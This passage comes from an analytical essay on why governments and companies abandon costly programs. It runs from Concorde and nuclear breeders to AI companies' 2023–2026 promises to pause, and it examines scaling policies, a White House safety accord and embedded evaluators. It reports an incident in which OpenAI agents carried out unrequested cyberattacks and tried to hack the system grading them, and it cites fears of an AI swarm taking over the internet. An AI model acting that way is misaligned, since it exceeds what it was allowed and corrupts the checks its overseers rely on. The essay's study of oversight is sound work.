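| Concorde, held to 16 aircraft, 1974 | Wilson and Giscard d'Estaing | no, but Wilson had kept it going | 80–90% of the cost of 16 | £80 million for Britain, plus any damages | Tu-144 | yes |
| American SST, 1971 | Congress | no, but it had funded it | two-thirds of the prototypes | $156 million | Concorde, Tu-144 | yes |
| Clinch River, 1983 | Congress | it had funded it throughout | 40% | $500 million | French, German and Japanese breeders | yes |
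| Kalkar, 1991 | a state government, then a federal minister | the state's ruling party had | all of construction | foreign partners' claims | Superphénix | yes |
| Superphénix, 1997 | Jospin's government | no | all of construction | partners' claims, plus cleanup due anyway | Russian and Japanese breeders | yes |
| Monju, 2016 | Abe's cabinet | his party had | all of construction | $3.2 billion, due anyway | Russian and Indian breeders | yes, but the breeder policy continued |
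| B-1, 1977 | Carter | no | little | limited by contract | Soviet Union | no, Reagan revived it in 1981 |
| A-12, 1991 | Cheney | no, but he had defended it | 36–50% of development | from a $1.35 billion refund to a $1.2 billion bill | Soviet Union, in decline | yes |

The table leaves out the Sentinel missile, which the Pentagon hasn't stopped, and the Constellation frigates, which the Navy cut back only a year ago.

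Governments stopped these programs at every stage, and three of the breeders were complete. So heavy spending doesn't make stopping impossible, but a list of stopped programs can't show whether it makes stopping less likely. Suppose governments stop 20 of every 100 early-stage programs and five of every 100 nearly finished ones. A list of the 25 stops would include five late ones, but it wouldn't show that the early programs were four times as likely to end, because it omits the programs that continued. Even that gap wouldn't prove the sunk cost effect, because a nearly finished program has less left to pay for.

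The pattern is clearer for closing costs, because none of these governments stopped a program when it expected closing to cost more than going on. Where the earlier sections have figures for both, stopping cost less than finishing, often by a wide margin. But a low closing cost doesn't guarantee a stop. Britain's published figures for Concorde also favored stopping at once, and the British and French governments still finished the 16 aircraft.

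The evidence on personal commitment is mixed. Only Carter and Jospin's government were clear outsiders. In the other six cases, those who stopped the program had earlier funded or defended it, or belonged to a party that had started it. But no president, prime minister or minister in the table stopped a program he had personally launched. That could mean that founders rarely admit a mistake, or just that big programs last longer than political careers, so the founder has usually left by the time anyone considers stopping. Being an outsider didn't make a stop last, since the only stop that a later leader reversed was Carter's.

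### Thirty abandoned megaprojects

Escalation research has mostly examined projects that kept going. *Managing Megaprojects*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, expresses the usual view that because of sunk costs, cancelling a megaproject under way "is rarely an option". *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2023) collects 30 exceptions, all infrastructure projects that their sponsors abandoned during construction. Most cost more than $1 billion. Eighteen were nuclear, including Clinch River and Kalkar. Six were oil and gas projects, and the rest included a dam, an airport, a brewery and Donald Trump's wall on the Mexican border.

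The researchers did no interviews. They worked from news reports, official websites, and industry and academic publications, all in English. They wrote down the reasons for each termination, grouped them into 23 categories, and merged those first into 13 and then into six "determinants". Their list of projects gives three determinants for each, with the most important apparently first. Counting them gives this result:

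| Determinant | Projects where it appears | Projects where it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-political: opposition from the public or politicians | 30 | 17 |
| Financial distress, including cost overruns | 26 | 8 |
| Regulatory: missing permits, new rules, sanctions | 18 | 2 |
| Environmental | 9 | 2 |
| Force majeure: war, pandemic or natural disaster | 5 | 1 |
| Technological: better technology became available | 2 | 0 |

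Politics appears in all 30 cases, but most large projects have opponents, including those that open on time, so it can't explain why these projects were stopped and others weren't. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues call environmental problems the third most common reason, although regulatory problems appear twice as often in their list.

Politics comes first in nine of the 12 non-nuclear projects but only eight of the 18 nuclear ones, so the large number of nuclear plants doesn't explain its importance. But the sample is effectively smaller than 30, because 12 of the projects are American reactors that their sponsors abandoned between 1980 and 1988, after growth in electricity demand had slowed across the country. Those 12 decisions are closer to one event than to 12 independent ones. Many of these reactors also belonged to private utilities, which don't answer to voters.

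The researchers then traced how projects end. In what they call the internal route, a project starts well, gets poor results, then gets worse ones, and ends. The V.C. Summer reactors in South Carolina followed this route. Construction began in 2013, late deliveries of reactor parts added more than $1.2 billion to the cost, a bankruptcy followed, and the owners abandoned the project in 2017. In the external route, something outside the project ends it quickly. Their examples are a change of government and the Chernobyl accident, which led Italian voters to reject nuclear power in a 1987 referendum.

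They also identify four common patterns of termination. In three, the government plays a large part in the final decision, by withdrawing money, enforcing rules or carrying out a referendum. A private sponsor decides only in the fourth, which they link to force majeure. Their example is a gas project in Mozambique, where Total withdrew its staff in 2021 after militants attacked a nearby town.

The study provides little evidence about sunk costs, because its project list doesn't give the amount spent at the time of termination. But a news headline in its source list describes one relevant case. Malaysia's previous government had paid 8.25 billion ringgit, about $2 billion, for two gas pipelines when only 13% of the work was complete. The new government cancelled both. Most of the money had been spent but most of the work remained, so the cancellation fits Conlon and Garland's finding about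 nearness to completion. It also fits the idea that new leaders find it easier to stop, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

The sample also can't show whether stops last, because the researchers excluded projects that had stopped and later resumed, such as Tokyo's Narita airport. The same rule would have excluded the B-1. Some of the 30 may still resume. The border wall counts as terminated in 2021, but construction resumed after Trump returned to office in 2025.

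### How often federal programs die

To find out how likely a program is to end, a researcher has to start with programs that are still running. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) did this in *After Enactment* for federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* puts the number of programs at 2,059.

Berry and his colleagues expected a Congress to be most likely to kill, cut or restructure programs inherited from a Congress with a very different party balance. The data supported this. Changes and terminations were more common after control of Congress switched parties, and program deaths jumped in Reagan's first year as president.

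Outright termination was still uncommon in any one year. According to a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, about 1% of programs are terminated each year during their first decade, and about 15% are terminated within 20 years. A 1% annual risk would end just under 10% of programs in the first ten years, so the risk would have to fall to about 0.6% a year in the second decade for the total to reach 15%.

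This decline could reflect escalation, with each program becoming harder to cancel as money and supporters accumulate, but the rate can also fall when no program's own risk changes. Suppose one program in ten is fragile, with a 10% chance of being cancelled each year, and the others are never cancelled. The overall cancellation rate starts at 1%. After ten years, about two-thirds of the fragile programs are gone, and the rate has fallen below 0.4%.

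The nearest comparable figures for weapons come from the 47 programs that breached the Nunn-McCurdy law's cost limits between 1997 and 2009. Between 4% and 15% of them ended because of the breach. A 1% annual risk of termination would end about 12% of programs over the same 13 years. The comparison is rough, since many of the breaches came late in the period and left little time for a cancellation. But all of these weapons programs were in trouble, and most of the domestic programs presumably weren't, so one would expect the weapons programs to be terminated much more often.

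This is much better evidence than the table that a change in who decides matters. But it isn't necessarily evidence about escalation, because a new majority may end even a program that works well if it never wanted what the program does. Party control also explains little about the two programs in the table that Congress ended. Democrats held both chambers when Congress funded the supersonic transport and when it ended the program. Republicans controlled the Senate by the time it rejected Clinch River, but their leader was the reactor's main protector.

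Ending an organization doesn't always end its work. In a study of terminated federal agencies, Lewis (2002) notes that the government usually transfers their functions elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Japan similarly gave up Monju but kept its breeder policy.

### Promising technologies that nobody pursued

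Most of the programs above looked poor by the time they ended. For AI, it matters more whether states and companies ever give up a technology that still looks valuable. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, surveyed such cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022). Elsewhere he describes a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation.

Some of Maas's examples are deliberate decisions by states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust" over an enemy. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a network like the internet. Cost and fear of accidents ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas found that the reasons were often money, political instability or quarrels between institutions. Treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seemed decisive in only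 a few cases.

He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and mostly overlook the ones they dropped. When people do notice a dropped technology, they often assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have.

Those biases are real, but a list of abandoned technologies has the opposite one. Claims that a technology was promising often come from the people who were trying to sell it, as with Boeing's forecast of up to 1,200 supersonic airliners. Some of Maas's cases of delay also involve no decision to hold back. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it. His nuclear weapons figures are more useful because they include the total number of programs. Most of the roughly 31–38 programs that states undertook or considered ended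 without a bomb. But a state that only considered a program had much less to give up than one that was running it.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

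One case of restraint is geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that, yet opposition from climate scientists and campaigners prevented most research. This restraint was fragile. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within about two years.

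Opposition to nuclear power lasted longer, partly because it kept plants expensive. Korzekwa argues that tighter regulation and public opposition from about 1970 led companies to build fewer plants and learn less about building them cheaply. The high cost gave later governments another reason not to build them. If he is right, restarting a technology can become more expensive each year that a long stop continues.

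The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process. Korzekwa thinks regulators can resist this kind of pressure because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

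He mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted in the first place. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. An AI company expects to keep much of the value of its own model, so restraint would be harder for it than these cases suggest. Maas also warns that some conditions that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long wait before any profitable use, are weak or absent in AI.

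### The Strategic Computing program

The American government has already dropped one large AI program. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Strategic Computing, which was meant to lead to general machine intelligence within ten years. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes the plan as a pyramid with machine intelligence at the top. Faster chips and parallel processors would support machine vision, speech recognition and language understanding. These would then support a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle-planning system.

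The American program won support partly because Japan had announced its own AI effort, the Fifth Generation program, in 1982, and American politicians feared losing their lead in technology. Congress insisted on concrete objectives and milestones before it would provide the money.

The program ran into trouble within a few years. Its systems worked only in the setting that engineers had built them for. A vision system that could guide a vehicle, for example, was no use in a factory. In 1985 Saul Amarel took over the DARPA office that ran the program. He thought the original goal too ambitious and redirected the work toward specific military uses. Congress cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million around the end of that year, and a new law then imposed automatic cuts across the government.

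Nobody announced that the program was cancelled. Managers wrote a plan for a second phase that merged "machine intelligence" into "software", but they never released it. After 1988 the program disappeared from annual reports and testimony to Congress, and by 1990 its AI goals were gone. A program for high-performance computing took its place. DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the original program between 1983 and 1993.

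Strategic Computing was probably easier to end than a reactor or a bomber, since managers could rename research projects and move the money without leaving a half-built plant. The milestones Congress demanded didn't lead to a public decision to stop. The rivalry with Japan had helped start the program but didn't keep it going.

It's hard to say which cause mattered most. Amarel arrived with doubts, the technology was disappointing, and the money was running short, all within about a year. DARPA might have protected a successful program from Congress's budget cuts. The same disappointing results might also have led to a request for more time if someone who believed in the program had been in charge.

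### Hindsight, new leaders and new evidence

In the 1980s, more computing power did not produce the general intelligence that DARPA's planners hoped for, and Salisbury's judgment that they had promised too much was fair. Since then, neural networks running on huge numbers of parallel processors have done much of what the planners wanted, and the bet on parallel computing now looks better than it did in 1990, or even in 2020. DARPA may still have been right to stop, because another billion dollars spent on the hardware of the time probably wouldn't have been enough. But a researcher sorting programs into sound and flawed ones might classify this one differently depending on the year in which they did the sorting.

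Hindsight affects the two kinds of research in opposite ways. People who study escalation look for bad projects that continued, while people who study restraint look for promising technologies that stopped. The American supersonic transport could serve as an example for either group. Congress gave up something valuable by stopping it if the measure is Boeing's forecasts, but avoided a large loss if the measure is Concorde's sales.

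The samples are also skewed toward well-known programs. Social Science Space's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023) describes a researcher who found it much easier to get information about failures than about successes when compiling a database of megaprojects. Sponsors who quietly dropped a program after a few months, or who continued a doubtful one that turned out well, are much less likely to appear in any list. The eight programs in the table have the same problem, since all are famous enough to have left memoirs, official papers and records of votes.

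When a new leader cancels a project, the old leader was not necessarily escalating, though people often assume so. Mexico City's $13 billion airport, which President Andrés Manuel López Obrador cancelled during construction after a public consultation, shows why. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2021) argue in *What does it take to kill a megaproject?* that politicians can use a misleading story about escalation to justify ending a project even when ending it isn't rational. Sainati, Juarez Cornelio and De Molli (2026) add in *All In or Fold* that new leaders often recast inherited projects as symbols of corruption or waste even though the technical assessments haven't changed.

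Superphénix is the closest match in the table, because a new government closed it on economic evidence that was more than a decade old. Most of the other stops didn't depend on a recent change of leader. Cheney defended the A-12 until the contractors admitted how late and expensive it would be. Abe had been in office for almost four years when his cabinet gave up Monju, after the regulator's finding and a new estimate of the restart cost. The Senate turned against the supersonic transport in 1970, before the members elected that year took their seats. So new evidence or a change in public opinion can be enough to stop a program without a new leader, at least when it is hard to ignore.

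With the B-1, the leader and the evidence changed at once, since Carter was new and cruise missiles had become a credible substitute. A new leader can also bring new evidence, as when the Pentagon's incoming officials adopted higher independent cost estimates in 2001. Their predecessors could have asked for the same estimates. A researcher who sees only a higher estimate followed by a cancellation would credit the evidence, even though the estimate was adopted because the leadership changed.

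## Promises to pause AI, from 2023 to December 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It never had to stop under this promise, which it withdrew in February 2026. Even so, nine months later it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Leaders of other companies also called for a slowdown in 2026, and six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, but little of this required anyone to stop anything.

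### The 2023 promise

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, dated September 19, 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. If those safeguards weren't ready, the company had to pause training until they were. The changelog in the third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), summarizes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

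Anthropic controlled nearly every part of this if-then commitment. It judged whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

Anthropic also left the policy's later levels largely undefined. It described the second and third in detail and hoped to fill in the rest once it better understood more capable models. Kennedy had similarly named sonic booms as a reason to end the supersonic transport without saying how much disturbance would be too much.

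Over the next two years Anthropic revised the policy three times. In October 2024 it turned one trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint" that required more tests instead of stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next level ready by the time its models reached the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It also added triggers, including one for models that can greatly speed up AI research.

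Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and early guesses about which abilities are dangerous should change with the evidence. But a company that can revise its triggers as its models approach them has much the same freedom the FAA had when it gave Boeing easier specifications.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

The version of February 24, 2026 was a complete rewrite. In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. When in doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, but it couldn't use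 an ambiguous result to persuade governments and other companies to act.

The company had found the third level affordable, but thought the higher ones might be impossible for any single company to meet. It cited a RAND report that calls the strongest security standard, meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". It had hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by then, but the emphasis in Washington had shifted to competitiveness and growth.

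Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, it argued, so a pause by one of them could increase it.

This is a serious argument, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. It says it already expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The promise therefore relied on governments stepping in, yet by the company's own account it applied regardless of what other developers did. When governments didn't step in, keeping the promise looked like a much greater sacrifice. The promise was time-inconsistent, like the one in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example.

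Anthropic could have defined the fourth and fifth levels so that they were easy to meet, but it says it chose not to because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This was better for outsiders, who would otherwise have seen a company keeping its word only on paper. But because Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it became expensive, we can learn little from the episode about whether a company would make a costly pause just because it had promised to.

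Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safeguards, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this strategy isn't worthwhile because Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and its success makes rivals race harder to build superintelligence. He adds that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its interests.

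### What the 2026 policy still promises

Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations unless others do too. It still promises to delay in some situations, all of which depend on competitors and involve "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

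| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much |
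| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the others and may be the most likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. One careless rival would rule out the second situation. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

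These terms are more believable than the 2023 promise because Anthropic would lose less by keeping them. It would delay only when it was ahead or its close rivals were also being careful. But if a rival caught up, being ahead would no longer be a reason to delay, even if the model was no safer.

The company's chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Trust must also approve the risk report. This check is useful because that argument is the easiest way to excuse a risky model. The board can still change the whole policy after consulting the Trust.

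Most of the other promises are about disclosure. Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. The policy gives them no power to stop a model. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its progress toward them, though it says the goals aren't hard commitments.

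### July and September 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and accelerate beyond anyone's understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" this progress. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

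The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the signers asked for a way to slow down together. They didn't ask for a pause or promise one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for a joint slowdown without waiting for the government.

By September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

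He published that essay on September 12. Within nine hours, three rivals had endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, said that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

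Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said this pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once and said the others would need cooperation. Some cooperation between companies would also need government support because it was legally difficult.

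The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company is waiting before it trains or uses a model. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and didn't need to wait for legislation.

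The companies had other reasons to speak up at that time. Congressional elections were 51 days away, some legislators were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks opposed the slowdown, but his test was fair because a company can slow its own work without permission.

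Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. OpenAI's actions in September were harder to interpret. Altman postponed its public share offering, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But postponing a share sale doesn't slow model development. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On September 29, OpenAI announced products designed to make its AI more persistent, capable and independent. The same day, The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders had disregarded staff's security concerns.

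### The White House accord

Also on September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Trump's administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text.

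The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator must then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board must oversee the work and receive reports.

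None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must pause. The auditor must assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls could pass if they worked as the company had designed them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that Congress was at an impasse. But the accord's text mentions possible future laws or regulations, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

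The accord may still do some good, because if a company's own auditor reports a failure to its board, the directors can't easily say later that nobody told them. Cheney could say that about the A-12 until June 1990, because officials who knew about the overrun didn't pass the information on. But the accord has no rule for what the directors must do with the report.

### Amodei's November essay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and it didn't yet meet the new standard. The delay was more concrete than anything the companies had offered in September. The headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) suggests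 that the news surprised outsiders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

This was a pause in the sense that it had an expected end, but it covered only one stage of one model's development, and Anthropic's other research continued. It also didn't result from a public promise. Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to delay in February, then set itself a new standard and told the public after it had acted. The decision suggests that a company can hold back without having promised to, but rivals and governments could not have planned on it.

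Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants to slow "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models help to build better AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60–90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

The waiting period is one of five principles he suggests for legislation, along with risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. He would let the government stop a company from releasing a model, training it, or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

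Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe it wasn't possible, "we would stop". This is an if-then commitment, but it depends on the company's own opinion, and he doesn't say what evidence would change that opinion.

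### How much time the delays buy

The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of these steps. The figures below are medians from the group's model (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Step | What the estimate assumes | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | research and development continue | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
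| 14-day wait | it applies throughout AI's takeoff | about 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Six weeks of delay may gain so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime and can improve the next model before its training starts. A waiting period does more because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and the ranges around the waiting-period estimates are wide. His group favors a much longer slowdown than Amodei does and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Even so, the estimated gain from the six-week delay would have to be too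 low by a factor of more than ten for the delay to gain a full month.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. He and Lifland can both be right, because releasing a model six weeks late could lose Anthropic customers even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities only a few days later. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), citing a Reuters report in *AI*, says Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

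Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei wants in law would gain two to five months. Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, might add more, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that slowing down by more than their lead would let China pull ahead. By his reasoning, a gain of more than about a year would need China's cooperation.

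### Talks with China

The United States and China have talked about AI but haven't publicly agreed to limit its development. Amodei notes that the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a state visit Trump hosted in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

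A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. In September, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

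### What it would cost to break each promise

The table below omits the September endorsements and the July statement because they contain no promise to slow down. It includes OpenAI's promise to take in evaluators.

| Promise | Trigger | Who judges it | Who can waive it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy, dropped in 2026 | a model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic | its board, by changing the policy | reputation |
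| Anthropic's 2026 terms about competitors | a highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | its chief executive and scaling officer | its board, by changing the policy | reputation |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | none, since access is continuous | each company | each company | reputation, and the evaluators would know |
| White House accord | none | company teams, an auditor and a board committee | each company | none specified |
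| Anthropic's six-week delay | its new standard isn't met | Anthropic | Anthropic | reputation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | a new frontier model is ready | Anthropic | Anthropic | reputation |
| Anthropic's promise to stop altogether | it no longer believes that safe AI is possible | Anthropic | Anthropic | reputation, if anyone could tell |

All of these promises are easier to waive than the Nunn-McCurdy law, under which the defense secretary can keep a program only by certifying specific findings in writing. An AI company can usually change its own policy. Anthropic promises to publish any change to its scaling policy by the day it takes effect, so it would have to withdraw its promise to pause publicly.

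A damaged reputation can hurt a company. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals become interested in a practice once a few candidates have turned them down over it. If so, a company that breaks a promise could lose researchers it needs. But Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise in February and was still able to sell shares to the public later that year.

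The law adds some pressure. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic covers those requirements in a separate document, so its scaling policy remains voluntary. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. Courts may make companies pay for harm their models cause, even if the companies hadn't promised to prevent it. Amodei thinks complying with a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from such claims, though he doubts that liability alone would be enough.

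Under Amodei's proposed law, a government agency rather than the company would set the waiting period and could block a dangerous model. In his November essay, Amodei called the proposal an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Lifland supports giving the government that power, though he expects disputes over which models are too dangerous because the science of measuring risk is so undeveloped. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. That might be easier to enforce, since an inspector would have to measure only how much computing power a company used, without judging how dangerous a model was.

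## What the record implies for an AI halt

The history of other expensive programs is an argument for letting a government block a dangerous model, as Amodei proposes, instead of leaving the decision to its developers. Sponsors seldom stop programs they have publicly backed, and the companies and governments behind frontier AI have publicly backed it. Their promises to stop are therefore weak unless someone else decides whether they stop, or they would face severe consequences for breaking those promises.

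### How well the premises hold up

Sponsors seldom end their own programs. None of the leaders who ended the eight programs compared earlier had personally launched the one he ended. But Cheney cancelled the A-12 less than nine months after defending it to Congress, and Congress ended two programs it had funded for years. It is also unclear why sponsors seldom stop. Federal domestic programs seldom end either, though most of them presumably aren't failing, and experiments on whether personal responsibility makes people persist have given mixed results. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to rely on a promise to stop, which mainly requires knowing how often sponsors stop. A new leader, for example, helps only if the old leader's pride was the obstacle.

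AI executives have at least as much at stake as any minister did. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But these executives have said for years that their product could be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10–25%. He could stop and truthfully say he had always warned that this might be necessary, whereas a minister who cancelled Concorde would have had to contradict what he had told Parliament.

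Amodei helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, and he says in his November essay that the company's track record "validates the overall strategy". He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If he concluded that nobody could build advanced AI safely, he would have to accept that his company had spent years speeding up something it should have opposed.

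Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can hold back when nobody forces it to. The argument is therefore about long stops, or stops made when stopping is very expensive, and no AI company has yet made either kind.

### How AI differs from the earlier programs

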